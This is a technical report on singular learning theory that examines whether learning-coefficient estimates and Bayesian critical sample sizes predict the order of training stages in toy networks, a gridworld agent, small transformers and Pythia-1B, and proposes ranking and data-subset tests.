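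This is the reverse of the autoencoder, where λ rose at every step. If the memorising and generalising solutions have the same training loss, the condition for a critical sample size reduces to

Δλ · log n + Δc = 0

Because λ is lower for the second solution than for the first, the posterior can switch from the first to the second as n grows only if the second has a higher constant. Otherwise the posterior puts more mass on the generalising solution at every n, and the training transition has no Bayesian counterpart.

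This does not clearly refute the antecedent claim, because a memorising solution fits only one particular set of examples. With more data it no longer fits, and a different memorising solution takes its place, so there is no fixed phase whose posterior mass can be followed as the sample size n grows. Cullen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the theory only to compare solutions on a fixed dataset, and they explicitly decline to equate sample size with training time. Their experiments varied training time and, across runs, the modulus, network width and training settings.

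They also derived formulas for λ in terms of the modulus p and the number of hidden units K. A memorising solution has a λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, and a typical generalising solution has λ = K(3p − 1)/2. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ is between about 2,783 and 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for generalising (author's arithmetic). By these formulas λ should rise as the network moves from memorising to generalising, but the measured λ fell.

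The two values are not quite comparable, because the first formula keeps the first layer of weights fixed and the second lets both layers vary. The second value is also lower if the trained network uses fewer distinct units than it has. But the network would have to use 343 or fewer for the value to fall below the top of the memorising range, and Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC grew in proportion to the width, even though networks of every width generalised. These formulas do not explain the measured fall in the LLC.

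### Stages in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* tests the theory on a network that controls a mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese is in a random cell with probability α and otherwise in the top-left corner. Reaching it in T steps gives a reward of γ^(T−1), where the discount rate γ is slightly below 1, so shorter routes give larger rewards. Regret, the shortfall from the best possible average return, replaces the loss.

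Training passed through three main phases. In the first, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. In the second, it heads for the corner and passes through the cheese if it lies on the way. In the third, it goes straight to the cheese. For 25 networks trained at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the mean LLC was 28.42 in the first phase, 126.17 in the second and 328.69 in the third. These settings produced two transitions more often than the others did.

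The LLC therefore rose at each transition, as the theory predicts. It also fell gradually late in the third phase, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Cullen and colleagues likewise saw the LLC keep falling after accuracy levelled off. A change in the LLC does not by itself mean that the network has entered a new phase.

The experiment varied training time, α and γ. It did not sample a posterior at different numbers of episodes.

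The order claim can still be roughly checked, because the rules of the game determine the regret of each policy. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the regret is about 0.51 in the first phase, 0.37 in the second and zero in the third (author's arithmetic, ignoring the time limit on episodes). The first transition raises the LLC by 98 and lowers the regret by 0.14, a ratio of about 700. The second raises the LLC by 203 and lowers the regret by 0.37, a ratio of about 540. If the constants are equal, the second transition has the smaller critical size, and the order claim fails.

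These data clearly show the average direction of change but do not settle the order of the critical sizes. The order would be right if the LLC of the middle phase were below 110 instead of 126, which is a small difference given that the estimates for that phase have a standard deviation of 47.

Every run at γ = 0.99 with α = 0.6 or 0.7 skipped the middle phase, as did some runs at γ = 0.98 with α = 0.7. Of the 12 combinations tested, these three have the largest second drop in regret relative to the first (author's arithmetic). If the LLCs are similar at all settings, the middle phase also lies furthest above the lower hull in these three, so the posterior would skip it too.

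This is the most suggestive agreement with the sequence claim in any of these systems, but the reward gradient could produce the same pattern even if the posterior played no role. At these settings, the mouse gains relatively little by going from the first policy to the second, and much more by learning to follow the cheese.

### What does not carry over to large networks

All these comparisons depend on knowing the phases. Chen and colleagues had an exact formula for the autoencoder's loss and could prove that their polygons were critical points. In the gridworld, the researchers could write down the few sensible strategies and measure how close a network was to each. A plateau in a language model's training record doesn't show which region of weights a posterior sample must be in to count as the same phase.

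Exact values of λ are also scarce. Even for the plain 4-gon, counting the fixed directions is not enough, because the loss has no single second derivative there. In the autoencoder with four features, the calculation gives 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on the side of approach. The gridworld had only estimates, and their spread was too wide to settle the order of two transitions.

Global sampling is the hardest part to replace, since NUTS failed at n = 4,000 even in a network with 18 weights. The researchers could recognise the failure partly because some chains were in 5+ and others in the 6-gon. If all six chains had started in 5+ and stayed there, comparing their phases would not have revealed that a better phase existed.

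## Learning coefficients and stage order in transformers

Researchers have no list of phases for a transformer like the list of polygons for the toy autoencoder, but they can estimate the LLC at many checkpoints of a training run and use its plateaus to mark off stages. They can then put the loss and estimated LLC at each boundary into the free energy formula to calculate a critical sample size for each stage, and check whether those sizes follow the same order as the stages.

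### How the estimator works

The estimator has two settings that matter here. Around a checkpoint w*, SGLD samples weights from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ · Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

The inverse temperature β controls how much the loss counts, and γ controls how hard the distribution pulls weights back towards w*. The estimate λ̂ is nβ times the difference between the average loss of the sampled weights and the loss at w*.

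A model with one weight and no pull shows why this works. If the loss rises as a·w², the average excess loss over the visited weights is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 for any positive a. If the loss rises as a·w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the result is 1/4. The volume law gives the same contributions to λ.

The pull changes the answer. A quadratic direction with curvature μ now contributes

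½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

This is close to 1/2 if μ is much larger than γ/(nβ) and close to zero if μ is much smaller. The estimator therefore roughly counts the directions steeper than γ/(nβ). The count depends on the settings unless there is a clear gap between steep and flat directions.

In theory, the inverse temperature β should be 1/log n. Hoogland and colleagues found this awkward for large n, because the SGLD steps then have to be so small that the gradient dominates the noise, so they sampled at a much higher temperature. For their language model, they replaced n with the SGLD batch size of 100, which gives nβ = 100/log 100 ≈ 21.7. For their regression model, the listed settings give nβ ≈ 66.7, whereas the theoretical value for the roughly one million sequences in the sampling dataset would be about 75,600 (this report's calculation).

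### Stages in two small transformers

The language model has two layers of attention heads, no other processing layers and about 3 million parameters. It learned to predict the next token in a subset of the Pile, a large collection of text.

The second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned in-context linear regression. Each sequence consists of pairs (x, y), where y is a linear function of x plus noise, and the network predicts y for each new x. The linear function, called the task, changes with each sequence, so the network has to infer it from the earlier pairs.

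Hoogland and colleagues located the stage boundaries by fitting a smooth curve to the estimates λ̂ and finding points where its slope against the logarithm of training time was zero or nearly zero. The result depends on the amount of smoothing, the checkpoint spacing and the definition of "nearly zero", but once these are fixed, the procedure needs no human judgement. The table combines their description of each stage with the changes tabulated in an early version of the paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*.

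| Stage | Steps | What forms | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Nothing significant found | −0.34 | +1.77 |
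| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Predictions near zero, whatever the context | −0.32 | +21.4 |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learning from the pairs in the context | −2.21 | +149 |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Many normalization weights shrink to zero | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | Nothing significant found | −0.029 | +3.56 |

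Several independent measurements support this division. At the end of LM1, the language model's loss is within 0.3 nats of the lowest possible loss for a model that sees only the current token. Removing its positional information barely affects its performance before LM2 but worsens it afterwards. In the regression model, performance on unusually large inputs gets worse during LR3 and LR4, even though the average loss still falls.

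The induction circuit develops over several stages. The heads that will form it begin to work together in LM2, before their attention patterns change. The previous-token heads strengthen during LM3 and LM4, and the induction heads appear in LM4.

Hoogland and colleagues repeated each experiment with five seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the data. LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five language models, but LM5 split into further stages in three of them. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5. The division into stages is therefore reproducible for a given architecture and dataset, but the researchers do not claim that other transformers develop the same way.

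### Stages in which the estimate falls

In stages LM3, LR3 and LR4, the estimated LLC and the loss both fall. If the constants are equal, such a transition has no critical sample size, which contradicts the antecedent claim. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

One reply is that the constants differ. For a crossing at sample size n, the later phase would need a constant higher by

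Δc = n · |ΔL| + |Δλ| · log n

At n = 1,000, this comes to about 191 for LM3 and 355 for LR4 (author's arithmetic). The largest difference in c between any two phases in the toy autoencoder's table was about 4.4, but larger networks can have larger differences. LR4 has about 50,000 weights, so with a standard normal prior, an average increase of 0.014 in the squared weight would be enough.

The known changes in LR4 have opposing effects on c. Many weights shrink towards zero, and a normal prior centred on zero makes such weights more probable, which lowers c. But the steepest directions of the loss become steeper from about step 120,000. In a regular model, a tenfold increase in curvature along one direction adds about 1.15 to c, so more than 300 directions would have to steepen that much to raise c by 355. Researchers could calculate the prior's contribution directly from the saved checkpoints.

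Another reply is that λ̂ may fall even when λ does not. The LLC is defined at a local minimum, and a mid-training checkpoint is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough, but they do not know why. Their working hypothesis is that parts of the model are at critical points for parts of the data. If so, λ̂ for the whole network may not correspond to any single phase. This reply also weakens the evidence from stages where λ̂ rises, because those estimates come from the same kind of checkpoint.

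A third possibility is that the network stays within one phase and moves to a point where more of its weights are free to vary. Then there is no transition, so the antecedent claim does not apply. This is plausible for LR3 and LR4, where the loss hardly changes and many weights become redundant. It is less plausible for LM3, where a new type of head forms and the loss falls by 0.18.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, offer a possible explanation of LM3. They estimated the LLC for one attention head at a time by letting only that head's weights vary. They suggest that heads in different layers start to coordinate around LM3 to predict more complex token patterns, and that this may displace what they had learned about simpler ones. That would be a reorganization, and calling it movement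 within a phase would require an independent definition of the phase. Without one, a researcher could count a plateau as a phase boundary when λ̂ rises and discount it when λ̂ falls, so no result could refute the antecedent claim.

### Ridge regression and memorization

Studying a transition between two known solutions avoids some of this ambiguity. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) examined such a transition in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using a larger regression transformer with 2.65 million parameters. They drew each training sequence's task from a fixed list of M tasks. They trained separate networks for values of M from 1 to 32,768, and one with an unlimited supply of new tasks.

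Two methods work well on such data. Ridge regression estimates the task from the pairs in the context by least squares, with a small penalty on large coefficients. It does not use the list, so it also works for new tasks. The memorizing solution averages all the tasks on the list, giving more weight to those that fit the context better. It has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution for any finite M, but it does badly on new tasks.

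The networks with M up to 128 ended close to the memorizing solution, and those with M of 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. For M from 16 to 128, the networks first moved towards ridge regression and then left it. Their loss on new tasks fell and later rose again. (A joint principal component analysis of all the runs shows the same detour.)

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy formula. As M grows, the memorizing solution should need more complex weights, while its advantage in loss over ridge regression should shrink. For small M, memorization would be simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so training should go straight to it. For intermediate M, memorization would be more accurate but more complex, so the posterior would concentrate on ridge regression at small sample sizes and on memorization at larger ones. The critical sample size, where this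 switch happens, should increase with M.

To check this, they estimated the LLC at the end of training, using the network with unlimited tasks for ridge regression and the networks with small M for memorization. For the smallest M, the memorizing solution had a lower LLC than ridge regression. Its LLC rose with M and crossed the ridge value at about the point where the detour began to appear. The loss gap shrank, as expected.

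This is better evidence than a rise in λ̂ along a single run, because the explanation links the sign of Δλ to whether a detour occurs, and it could have been wrong. The timing also changes in the expected direction, with the lowest loss on new tasks coming later as M increases. It came at step 2,570 for M = 16, step 3,180 for M = 32 and step 14,700 for M = 128, or after about 2.6 million, 3.3 million and 15 million sequences at 1,024 per step.

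The agreement is incomplete, however. The estimated LLC of the memorizing solution stopped rising after M = 32, so most of the delay between M = 32 and M = 128 would have to come from the shrinking loss gap. A smaller loss gap could also slow gradient descent directly, because leaving ridge regression reduces the loss by less. The SGLD chains for the small-M networks also had not fully settled.

Carroll and colleagues also tracked the LLC during training. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the LLC rose sharply as the network moved away from ridge regression. For larger intermediate values, the rise was weak or absent because this move happened close to the time when the LLC fell in every network. They suspect that a weight collapse like the one in LR3 and LR4 caused the fall. If the falling estimates reflect the phases themselves, these runs raise the same problem for the antecedent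 claim.

#### Networks that never memorize

For large M, the networks reached ridge regression and stayed there until training ended at 150,000 steps, or 153.6 million sequences. If a network can implement the memorizing solution with a lower loss than ridge regression, the posterior must eventually put more weight on the memorizing solution, whatever its LLC. Carroll and colleagues describe the failure to switch as a possible case of "non-Bayesian pre-training".

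The critical sample size might be larger than the number of sequences seen. Suppose, for illustration, that the memorizing solution had an LLC 100 higher. The crossing would then lie beyond 153.6 million sequences only if that solution's loss advantage were below about 0.000012. Carroll and colleagues also point out that, near the threshold between the two outcomes, the loss on new tasks was lowest around step 30,000, long before the end of training.

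Alternatively, the network may be too small to store so many tasks accurately. The posterior would then have no low-loss phase to switch to. Smaller architectures had slightly lower thresholds, which fits this explanation. The collapse of weights could also leave the network unable to change further. Carroll and colleagues don't settle on any of these explanations.

These runs do not contradict the antecedent claim, which allows for posterior transitions that do not occur in training. They would count against the sequence claim if someone showed that the network could memorize 362 or more tasks and that the critical size was below 153.6 million.

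### A ranking test

Researchers could test the order claim in a larger model using ordinary checkpoints. They would fix the rule for finding plateaus in advance, estimate L and λ at each plateau, and calculate −Δλ/ΔL between consecutive plateaus. If the constants are equal, a larger ratio means a larger critical size, so the order claim implies that the ratios should increase over training.

Steps without a critical size should count as failures. Leaving them out would remove the cases that matter most.

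Neighbouring ratios share a plateau, so their errors are related. If λ̂ is too high at the middle one of three plateaus, the first ratio will be too large and the second too small. Researchers should repeatedly draw plausible values of λ and L for every plateau, recalculate the complete order each time, and report how often it matches the order in training. They should also repeat the test for several training seeds. A random ordering would be correct one time in six for three transitions and one time in 120 for five.

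The two transformers studied by Hoogland and colleagues are much smaller than the networks the test is meant for, but the values published for them are enough for a trial (author's arithmetic). The first stage of each model starts from random weights, which are not a plateau, so strictly the test does not apply to that stage's row.

| Stage | −Δλ̂/ΔL | Critical n | Steps completed by its end |
|---|---|---|---|
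| LM1 | 11.3 | 42 | 900 |
| LM2 | 18.4 | 81 | 6,500 |
| LM3 | −8.7 | none | 8,500 |
| LM4 | 21.6 | 99 | 17,000 |
| LM5 | 5.2 | 14 | 50,000 |
| LR1 | 66.9 | 401 | 1,000 |
| LR2 | 67.4 | 405 | 40,000 |
| LR3 | −176 | none | 126,000 |
| LR4 | −882 | none | 320,000 |
| LR5 | 123 | 824 | 500,000 |

At face value, the language model fails the test, because LM3 has no critical size and LM5 has the smallest one although it comes last. LM1, LM2 and LM4 are in the right order, but only if LM3 and LM4 are kept separate. If they are treated as a single transition from common token sequences to a complete induction circuit, the critical size is 47, which would put that transition before LM2.

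For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 4.2 between repeated estimates, averaged over training. If the errors at different checkpoints are independent, a difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of about 5.9. The critical sizes for LR1 and LR2 then have one-standard-deviation ranges of about 270 to 540 and 385 to 425, so their order is undecided. For LR5, even the sign of Δλ is uncertain. The fall in LR4, by contrast, is more than seven times the standard deviation. (Hoogland and colleagues reuse the same random noise at every checkpoint, so the errors probably cancel in part and the ranges may be too wide.)

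The critical sizes are also far below the number of samples the networks had seen. Each step uses at least one sequence, so the regression model had processed at least 40,000 sequences by the end of LR2, about a hundred times the predicted 405. At the 1,024 sequences per step that Carroll and colleagues used, it would have processed 41 million. This mismatch is consistent with the order claim, and also with the timing claim if the same conversion from sample size to training time fits every transition.

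### Whether the estimates can support the test

#### The effect of the sampling temperature

The ratios for LR1 and LR2 are almost equal to each other, and also to 66.7, the value of nβ at which the sampler ran. This is probably no coincidence. If V is the average loss of the visited weights, then λ̂ = nβ · (V − L), and

−Δλ̂/ΔL = nβ · (1 − ΔV/ΔL)

If V stays the same between two checkpoints, the ratio of the rise in λ̂ to the fall in loss is nβ, whatever the network has learned in between. From the start of training to the end of LR2, the network's loss fell by 2.53, while V changed by only about 0.03 (author's arithmetic), so the rise in λ̂ is almost exactly the fall in loss multiplied by nβ, which is 66.7. If λ̂ was close to zero at the start, the weights sampled at the end of LR2 performed about as badly as the untrained network.

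LM4 shows the same effect, with a ratio of 21.6 and an nβ of 21.7. Since nβ was set to m/log m with a batch size m of 100, solving for the critical size gives a value close to 100, so the 99 in the table mostly reflects the sampler's batch size.

In the falling stages, by contrast, V fell by about 0.25 in LR3 and 0.71 in LR4, much more than the network's own loss did. The network had become more tolerant of disturbance, which the loss curve does not show. The falling estimates, which are a problem for the antecedent claim, are therefore more informative than the rising estimates that seem to support it.

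The temperature also limits what the estimator can measure in the larger regression model. For M = 128, a critical size equal to the 15 million sequences seen would require the difference in λ to be about 910,000 times the loss gap. If the loss gap were 0.01, λ would have to differ by about 9,100. Carroll and colleagues sampled at nβ = 30, where a difference that large would mean an excess loss of about 300, far above the loss of about 8 that always predicting zero gives on new tasks. Estimates at this temperature can show which solution is less tolerant of disturbance, but they cannot give a critical size in the millions.

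#### Checks against known values

A 2024 theorem by Aoyagi gives the exact learning coefficients of deep linear networks, so the estimator can be checked against it. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) did this for large networks with random depths, widths and ranks. The estimates agreed with the theorem both at minima that Furman and Lau constructed and at minima that gradient descent found.

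They also compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at each step. In small ReLU networks, the two gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Noise from small batches is therefore unlikely to be the main source of error, at least in networks of that size.

Neither check covers the checkpoints that the ranking test needs. Furman and Lau tracked λ̂ while training a deep linear network, and it rose each time the loss fell and the network moved from one saddle to the next. But the exact values apply to minima, so they could not be used to check these estimates. Furman and Lau also leave open whether the estimator is accurate in nonlinear networks, for which nobody has derived the true values.

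Wang and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee the LLC values for transformers, but they have reason to believe the order is right. If one attention head has a higher estimate than another, its true LLC should also be higher. The ranking test needs more than the correct order, because it compares differences in λ. Suppose the loss falls by 0.01 at each of two steps and the true λ goes from 10 to 20 to 40. The ratios of the increase in λ to the fall in loss are 1,000 and 2,000, in the right order. An estimator that returned 10, 30 and 40 would keep the three values in order but reverse the ratios.

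#### Pythia-1B

Researchers have already applied the LLC and related methods to much larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, cite earlier work on Pythia, an open family of language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on a 9-billion-parameter reward model. They argue that the earlier work had no reference for how far the sampler may move the weights.

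Ji and colleagues' own study used all 154 public training checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The model's task was to close nested brackets correctly. They divided the model into 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 other processing blocks) and used interventions to identify 26 that carry out the task. They then measured how the loss changes near each component's weights.

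Standard SGLD settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the samples. The problem in the small regression model therefore seems to persist at a billion parameters.

Ji and colleagues instead accepted only weights that preserved the model's behaviour. Among other conditions, the average loss could change by at most 0.1 nats and the accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. They drew 256 random changes to the weights for each pairing of a component with a checkpoint. All 256 met the conditions in 99.96% of pairings when the changes were 2.5% of a weight's typical size, in 88.5% when they were 10%, and in 52% when they were 20%.

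Within this region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. Curvature alone predicted the average rise in loss to within 0.04% for the smallest of these changes. The leading correction, from fourth-order terms, was only 0.032% of the LLC estimate at an intermediate temperature. The estimator therefore captured almost none of the difference between the learning coefficient and a simple count of curved directions.

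The estimate also kept growing with the inverse temperature. A hundredfold increase raised it about sixteenfold, roughly a 0.6 power law, because the curvatures range from steep to flat without a gap. These measurements therefore do not give a single λ to use in the free energy formula. The order of the ratios in the ranking test could change with the temperature unless the estimate grew by the same factor at every checkpoint.

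Whether the LLC estimate rises or falls during training may depend on the setting. At high temperature, the estimate is proportional to a component's total curvature. Ji and colleagues found that this curvature fell by a median factor of 9.4 during training, then rose again late. The LLC of the small transformers mostly rose as they learned. The two results are not directly comparable, because Ji and colleagues measured single components on one bracket task and used the model's own predictions as the reference.

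The wider-ranging samples have some value, since the standard estimates tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance back to the last unmatched bracket (a partial rank correlation of 0.46), while none of the local measurements did. But the part of the estimate that goes beyond curvature mostly followed a trend shared by the whole model and did not identify which components mattered for the task.

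Ji and colleagues did not calculate critical sample sizes or test the order of stages. A ranking test on a model of this size would have to report the order at several temperatures and several limits on how far the samples may move. It would also have to report the average loss of the sampled weights at each plateau, so that readers could see how much of each change in λ̂ comes from the checkpoint's own loss.

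## Training separate networks on nested data subsets

Researchers can also vary the sample size n directly, by training separate networks on datasets of different sizes. For each structure, such as an induction head, they find its onset in n (the smallest dataset on which it forms) and its onset in steps (the training step at which it forms in one long run). If the order claim holds, and if fully trained networks resemble samples from the posterior, the structures should form in the same order on both scales.

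This method needs no estimate of λ, so it avoids the problem of the sampler's temperature. But the simplest version of the experiment produces agreement automatically, and a more careful version has to deal with memorization.

### Building the subsets

The experimenter shuffles the full dataset once, then takes the first 128 sequences, the first 256, the first 512 and so on, so each subset contains all the smaller ones. This makes it less likely that a structure will form at n = 1,024 but not at 2,048 merely because the smaller sample happened to contain better examples of it, as could happen with independently drawn subsets.

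*Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues, 2026) built subsets in this way for a very small language model. The full training set had 131,072 sequences of news text, each 1,024 tokens long, and the model was trained on eleven subsets, from 2^7 to 2^17 sequences. The model had one layer with a single attention head. Its token embeddings and output layer came from GPT-2, an older language model, and stayed fixed, so training changed only about 2.4 million attention weights. Every run used batches of 16, a constant learning rate and 150 epochs (passes over the data).

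Accuracy on held-out text rose with subset size, with diminishing returns. Training on about 7% of the data gave 80% of the full-data accuracy, and training on about 30% gave 90%. Subsets of 4,096 sequences or more had almost the same word frequencies as the full dataset. This suggests that they represent common words well, but representing a rare grammatical construction well may take far more sequences.

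Wiegand and colleagues measured only loss, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) and accuracy. They did not look for structures inside the network, record onsets or estimate the LLC. Their model had only one attention layer, so it could not have formed ordinary induction heads. The study is a good template for building the datasets, but it does not test the order claim.

It also shows how easily the amount of data can be confounded with the amount of training. At 150 epochs, the smallest subset gives 1,200 training steps and the largest about 1.2 million (author's arithmetic). One passage in the paper wrongly describes the larger subsets as receiving fewer steps. In a separate comparison that used the same number of steps for every subset, accuracy again improved with subset size at first, but the largest subsets brought no consistent further gain.

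### Why a single pass proves nothing

Suppose two networks start from the same weights and train with the same constant learning rate and a batch size of 16. One trains once through the first 65,536 sequences of a dataset, which takes 4,096 steps. The other trains once through all 131,072 sequences in the same order. Each update depends only on the next batch, the current weights and the optimizer's running averages, so the first 4,096 updates are the same for both. The shorter run therefore ends with the same weights as the longer run's checkpoint at step 4,096, apart from hardware rounding errors.

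A structure that forms at step t therefore first appears at n = 16t, rounded up to the next subset size. Apart from ties caused by the rounding, structures must appear in the same order as n increases as they do during training. This is true for any network and any data, and it does not depend on Bayesian learning.

Using different seeds does not solve the problem, because a random subset in random order is statistically the same as the beginning of a random ordering of the full dataset. Networks trained for one pass on n sequences therefore match, on average, checkpoints taken after n sequences, and any differences between individual runs only reflect noise between seeds. Decaying the learning rate towards the end of each run does break this equivalence, but the differences would then come from the decay.

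In the news-text study's robustness check, the mean validation loss over five seeds after one epoch was 11.24 for subsets of 128 sequences, 8.21 for 1,024 and 6.34 for 65,536. The networks trained on larger subsets had also taken more steps (8, 64 and 4,096, respectively). A single long run should give about the same losses at those steps, so the differences probably come from the number of steps rather than the subset size.

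*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) tests the claim that learning progresses "as training time or dataset size increases" on a 165-million-parameter model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. The model trained for one epoch on about 10 billion tokens, and its later checkpoints produced text with longer-range correlations. In a single epoch, the amount of data seen grows in proportion to training time, so the result cannot show which of them matters.

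### A grid of dataset size and steps

To separate the two, researchers would have to train a network on each subset for many passes and check for the structure at every combination of dataset size n and training step t. This requires only one run per subset, because checkpoints from that run cover every value of t.

Some cells still contain no new information. When t is below n divided by the batch size, the network has not finished its first pass through the data, so a larger dataset would have made no difference. The effects of n and t can be distinguished only in cells where data repeat.

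In an invented example, a structure forms at step 4,096 in a single pass with batches of 16, after the network has seen 65,536 sequences. The table gives the step at which the structure would form on each subset under three assumptions.

| Subset size | Only distinct data matter | Only steps matter | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 65,536 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
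| 32,768 | never | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 16,384 | never | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 8,192 | never | 4,096 | never |

On a graph with n on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical, the onset boundary is flat at t = 4,096 for large n in all three cases. If only distinct data matter, the boundary becomes vertical at n = 65,536, where the first pass ends. If only steps matter, it stays flat for all n. If the structure needs both a minimum amount of data and a minimum number of steps, the boundary becomes vertical at a smaller n, here 16,384. A real boundary would probably have a rounded corner, with smaller datasets needing more steps.

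The onset in n is the position of the vertical part, and the onset in steps is the height of the flat part. When both n and steps matter, a structure's position does not determine its height, so several structures could appear in a different order in n than in steps. Testing the order claim requires comparing these two orders.

If only distinct data matter for every structure, the two orders will agree again. This time the agreement would be informative, because each structure could have formed during the repeated passes over a smaller subset but did not. It would also support the simplest version of the timing claim, in which the equivalent sample size is the number of examples processed.

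A structure with a completely flat boundary has no measurable onset in n. Its critical sample size might still be below the smallest subset, so researchers should test smaller subsets before treating the structure as evidence against the antecedent claim. They should also make weight decay inversely proportional to n to keep the implied prior fixed.

### Repeated data and memorization

The informative cells are also the ones where a network can start to memorize its training set. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart measured when this happens in diffusion models, which learn to generate images or text by removing noise (*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, 2025). They trained image models with about half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 pictures, and text models with 165 million parameters on 16,384 to 262,144 tokens.

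In every case, the loss on new data first fell along with the training loss. Then the two losses diverged, and the models began to reproduce training examples. The number of training steps before this happened was roughly proportional to the size of the dataset. Until then, the choice of data hardly mattered. Two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity faces generated nearly identical images from the same starting noise.

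This creates a second way for the two orders to agree automatically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorization starts at step 2n and prevents any new structure from forming. Structures A, B and C need 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 steps to form, and none needs a minimum amount of distinct data. A will then form only on datasets larger than 500 examples, B above 2,000 and C above 8,000. The onsets in n are in the same order as the onsets in steps and proportional to them. An experimenter might see this as strong support for the timing claim, even though the data size only determined how long each structure had to form.

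Favero and colleagues found a similar pattern in models learning an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. On moderately sized datasets, a model learned only the lowest levels before it began to memorize, but on larger ones it learned the whole grammar first. They also analysed kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates some networks. As in the invented example, the time needed to generalize does not depend on dataset size, while the time needed to memorize grows at least in proportion to dataset size.

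Researchers can check for this by recording when memorization starts on every subset. In the example, memorization on 4,000 examples starts at step 8,000, which leaves ample time for B to form at step 4,000. If B were still missing, a shortage of distinct data would be the better explanation. If every missing structure needed more steps than were available before memorization started, the onsets in n add no independent evidence.

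It is uncertain how well these results transfer to next-token prediction models. Wiegand and colleagues trained such a model on repeated data, but selected the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run and did not measure when memorization began. They cite earlier work in which repeating data helped for a limited number of epochs, after which the gains fell sharply. A grid for a large language model would therefore need its own memorization measurements.

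### Studies that cover part of the grid

Berman, Heckman and Klinger (2022) in effect measured one row of the grid in *On the Dynamics of Inference and Learning*. They trained image classifiers on increasing amounts of data and reduced the number of epochs in proportion, so the total amount of training stayed fixed. They trained for 4 epochs on 60,000 images, which implies 80 epochs on 3,000.

The theory of Berman and colleagues describes Bayesian updating near a single best parameter. In the simplest case, it predicts that the loss falls as a power law in the amount of data, with exponent 1. Over ten trials per setting, the exponents were 0.74 and 1.01 for two networks on handwritten digits and 1.32 for a network on pictures of clothing. On a harder set of colour photographs, an exponential curve fitted better than a power law. Berman and colleagues attribute the deviations to hidden variables,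 parameters that the updating leaves out. Hidden variables can account for exponents above or below 1 and for exponential decay, so the theory would have been hard to refute. The researchers measured only the final loss, not the order in which structures form.

In a 2021 comparison known as the Deep Bootstrap, Nakkiran and colleagues examined the role of training steps more directly. They trained image classifiers for the same number of steps on either fresh or reused images. Test errors were similar until the networks had nearly fitted the reused images. Until then, the number of steps affected test error more than the number of distinct images did.

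Two other 2021 studies of language models each covered one of the two scales. Zhang and colleagues probed models pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words, while Leo Liu and colleagues probed checkpoints from across the training of RoBERTa, a model of the same type. In both studies, most grammatical knowledge appeared before much of the factual or commonsense knowledge. This agreement is weak evidence because two broad categories would appear in the same order half the time by chance.

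None of these studies followed several internal structures across both n and t, and no published study appears to have done so in a large network.

### From a trained network to the posterior

Even a complete grid of training runs would describe only gradient descent. The network at the end of a run on n samples is not a draw from the posterior at n, so researchers need evidence that trained networks and posterior samples agree before they can connect an onset in n with a critical sample size.

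The closest such evidence comes from a very small network. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a single attention head that has to copy the previous token, as the first half of an induction circuit does. They derived the most probable attention pattern under the posterior for each training-set size and compared it with posterior samples from SGLD and with networks trained by Adam, a standard optimizer.

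With softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use, the head spreads its attention evenly over the context when data are scarce. At about 300 training sequences, its attention jumps to the previous token and the loss drops abruptly. In the theory, this change is a Bayesian phase transition between two local minima of the free energy. The trained networks and the posterior samples agreed almost exactly with each other and with the theory.

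With linear attention, a simplified variant, the change was more gradual. The head first ignored the context, then attended to all of it equally, and slowly shifted towards the previous token. Some training runs can get stuck in a local minimum with this variant, so Lavie and colleagues trained several networks at each size and reported only those that had reached the global minimum. With softmax attention, every run reached it. This selection makes sense for checking their theory, but the discarded runs matter as much as the others for the present question, because they ended at a solution different from the one the posterior prefers.

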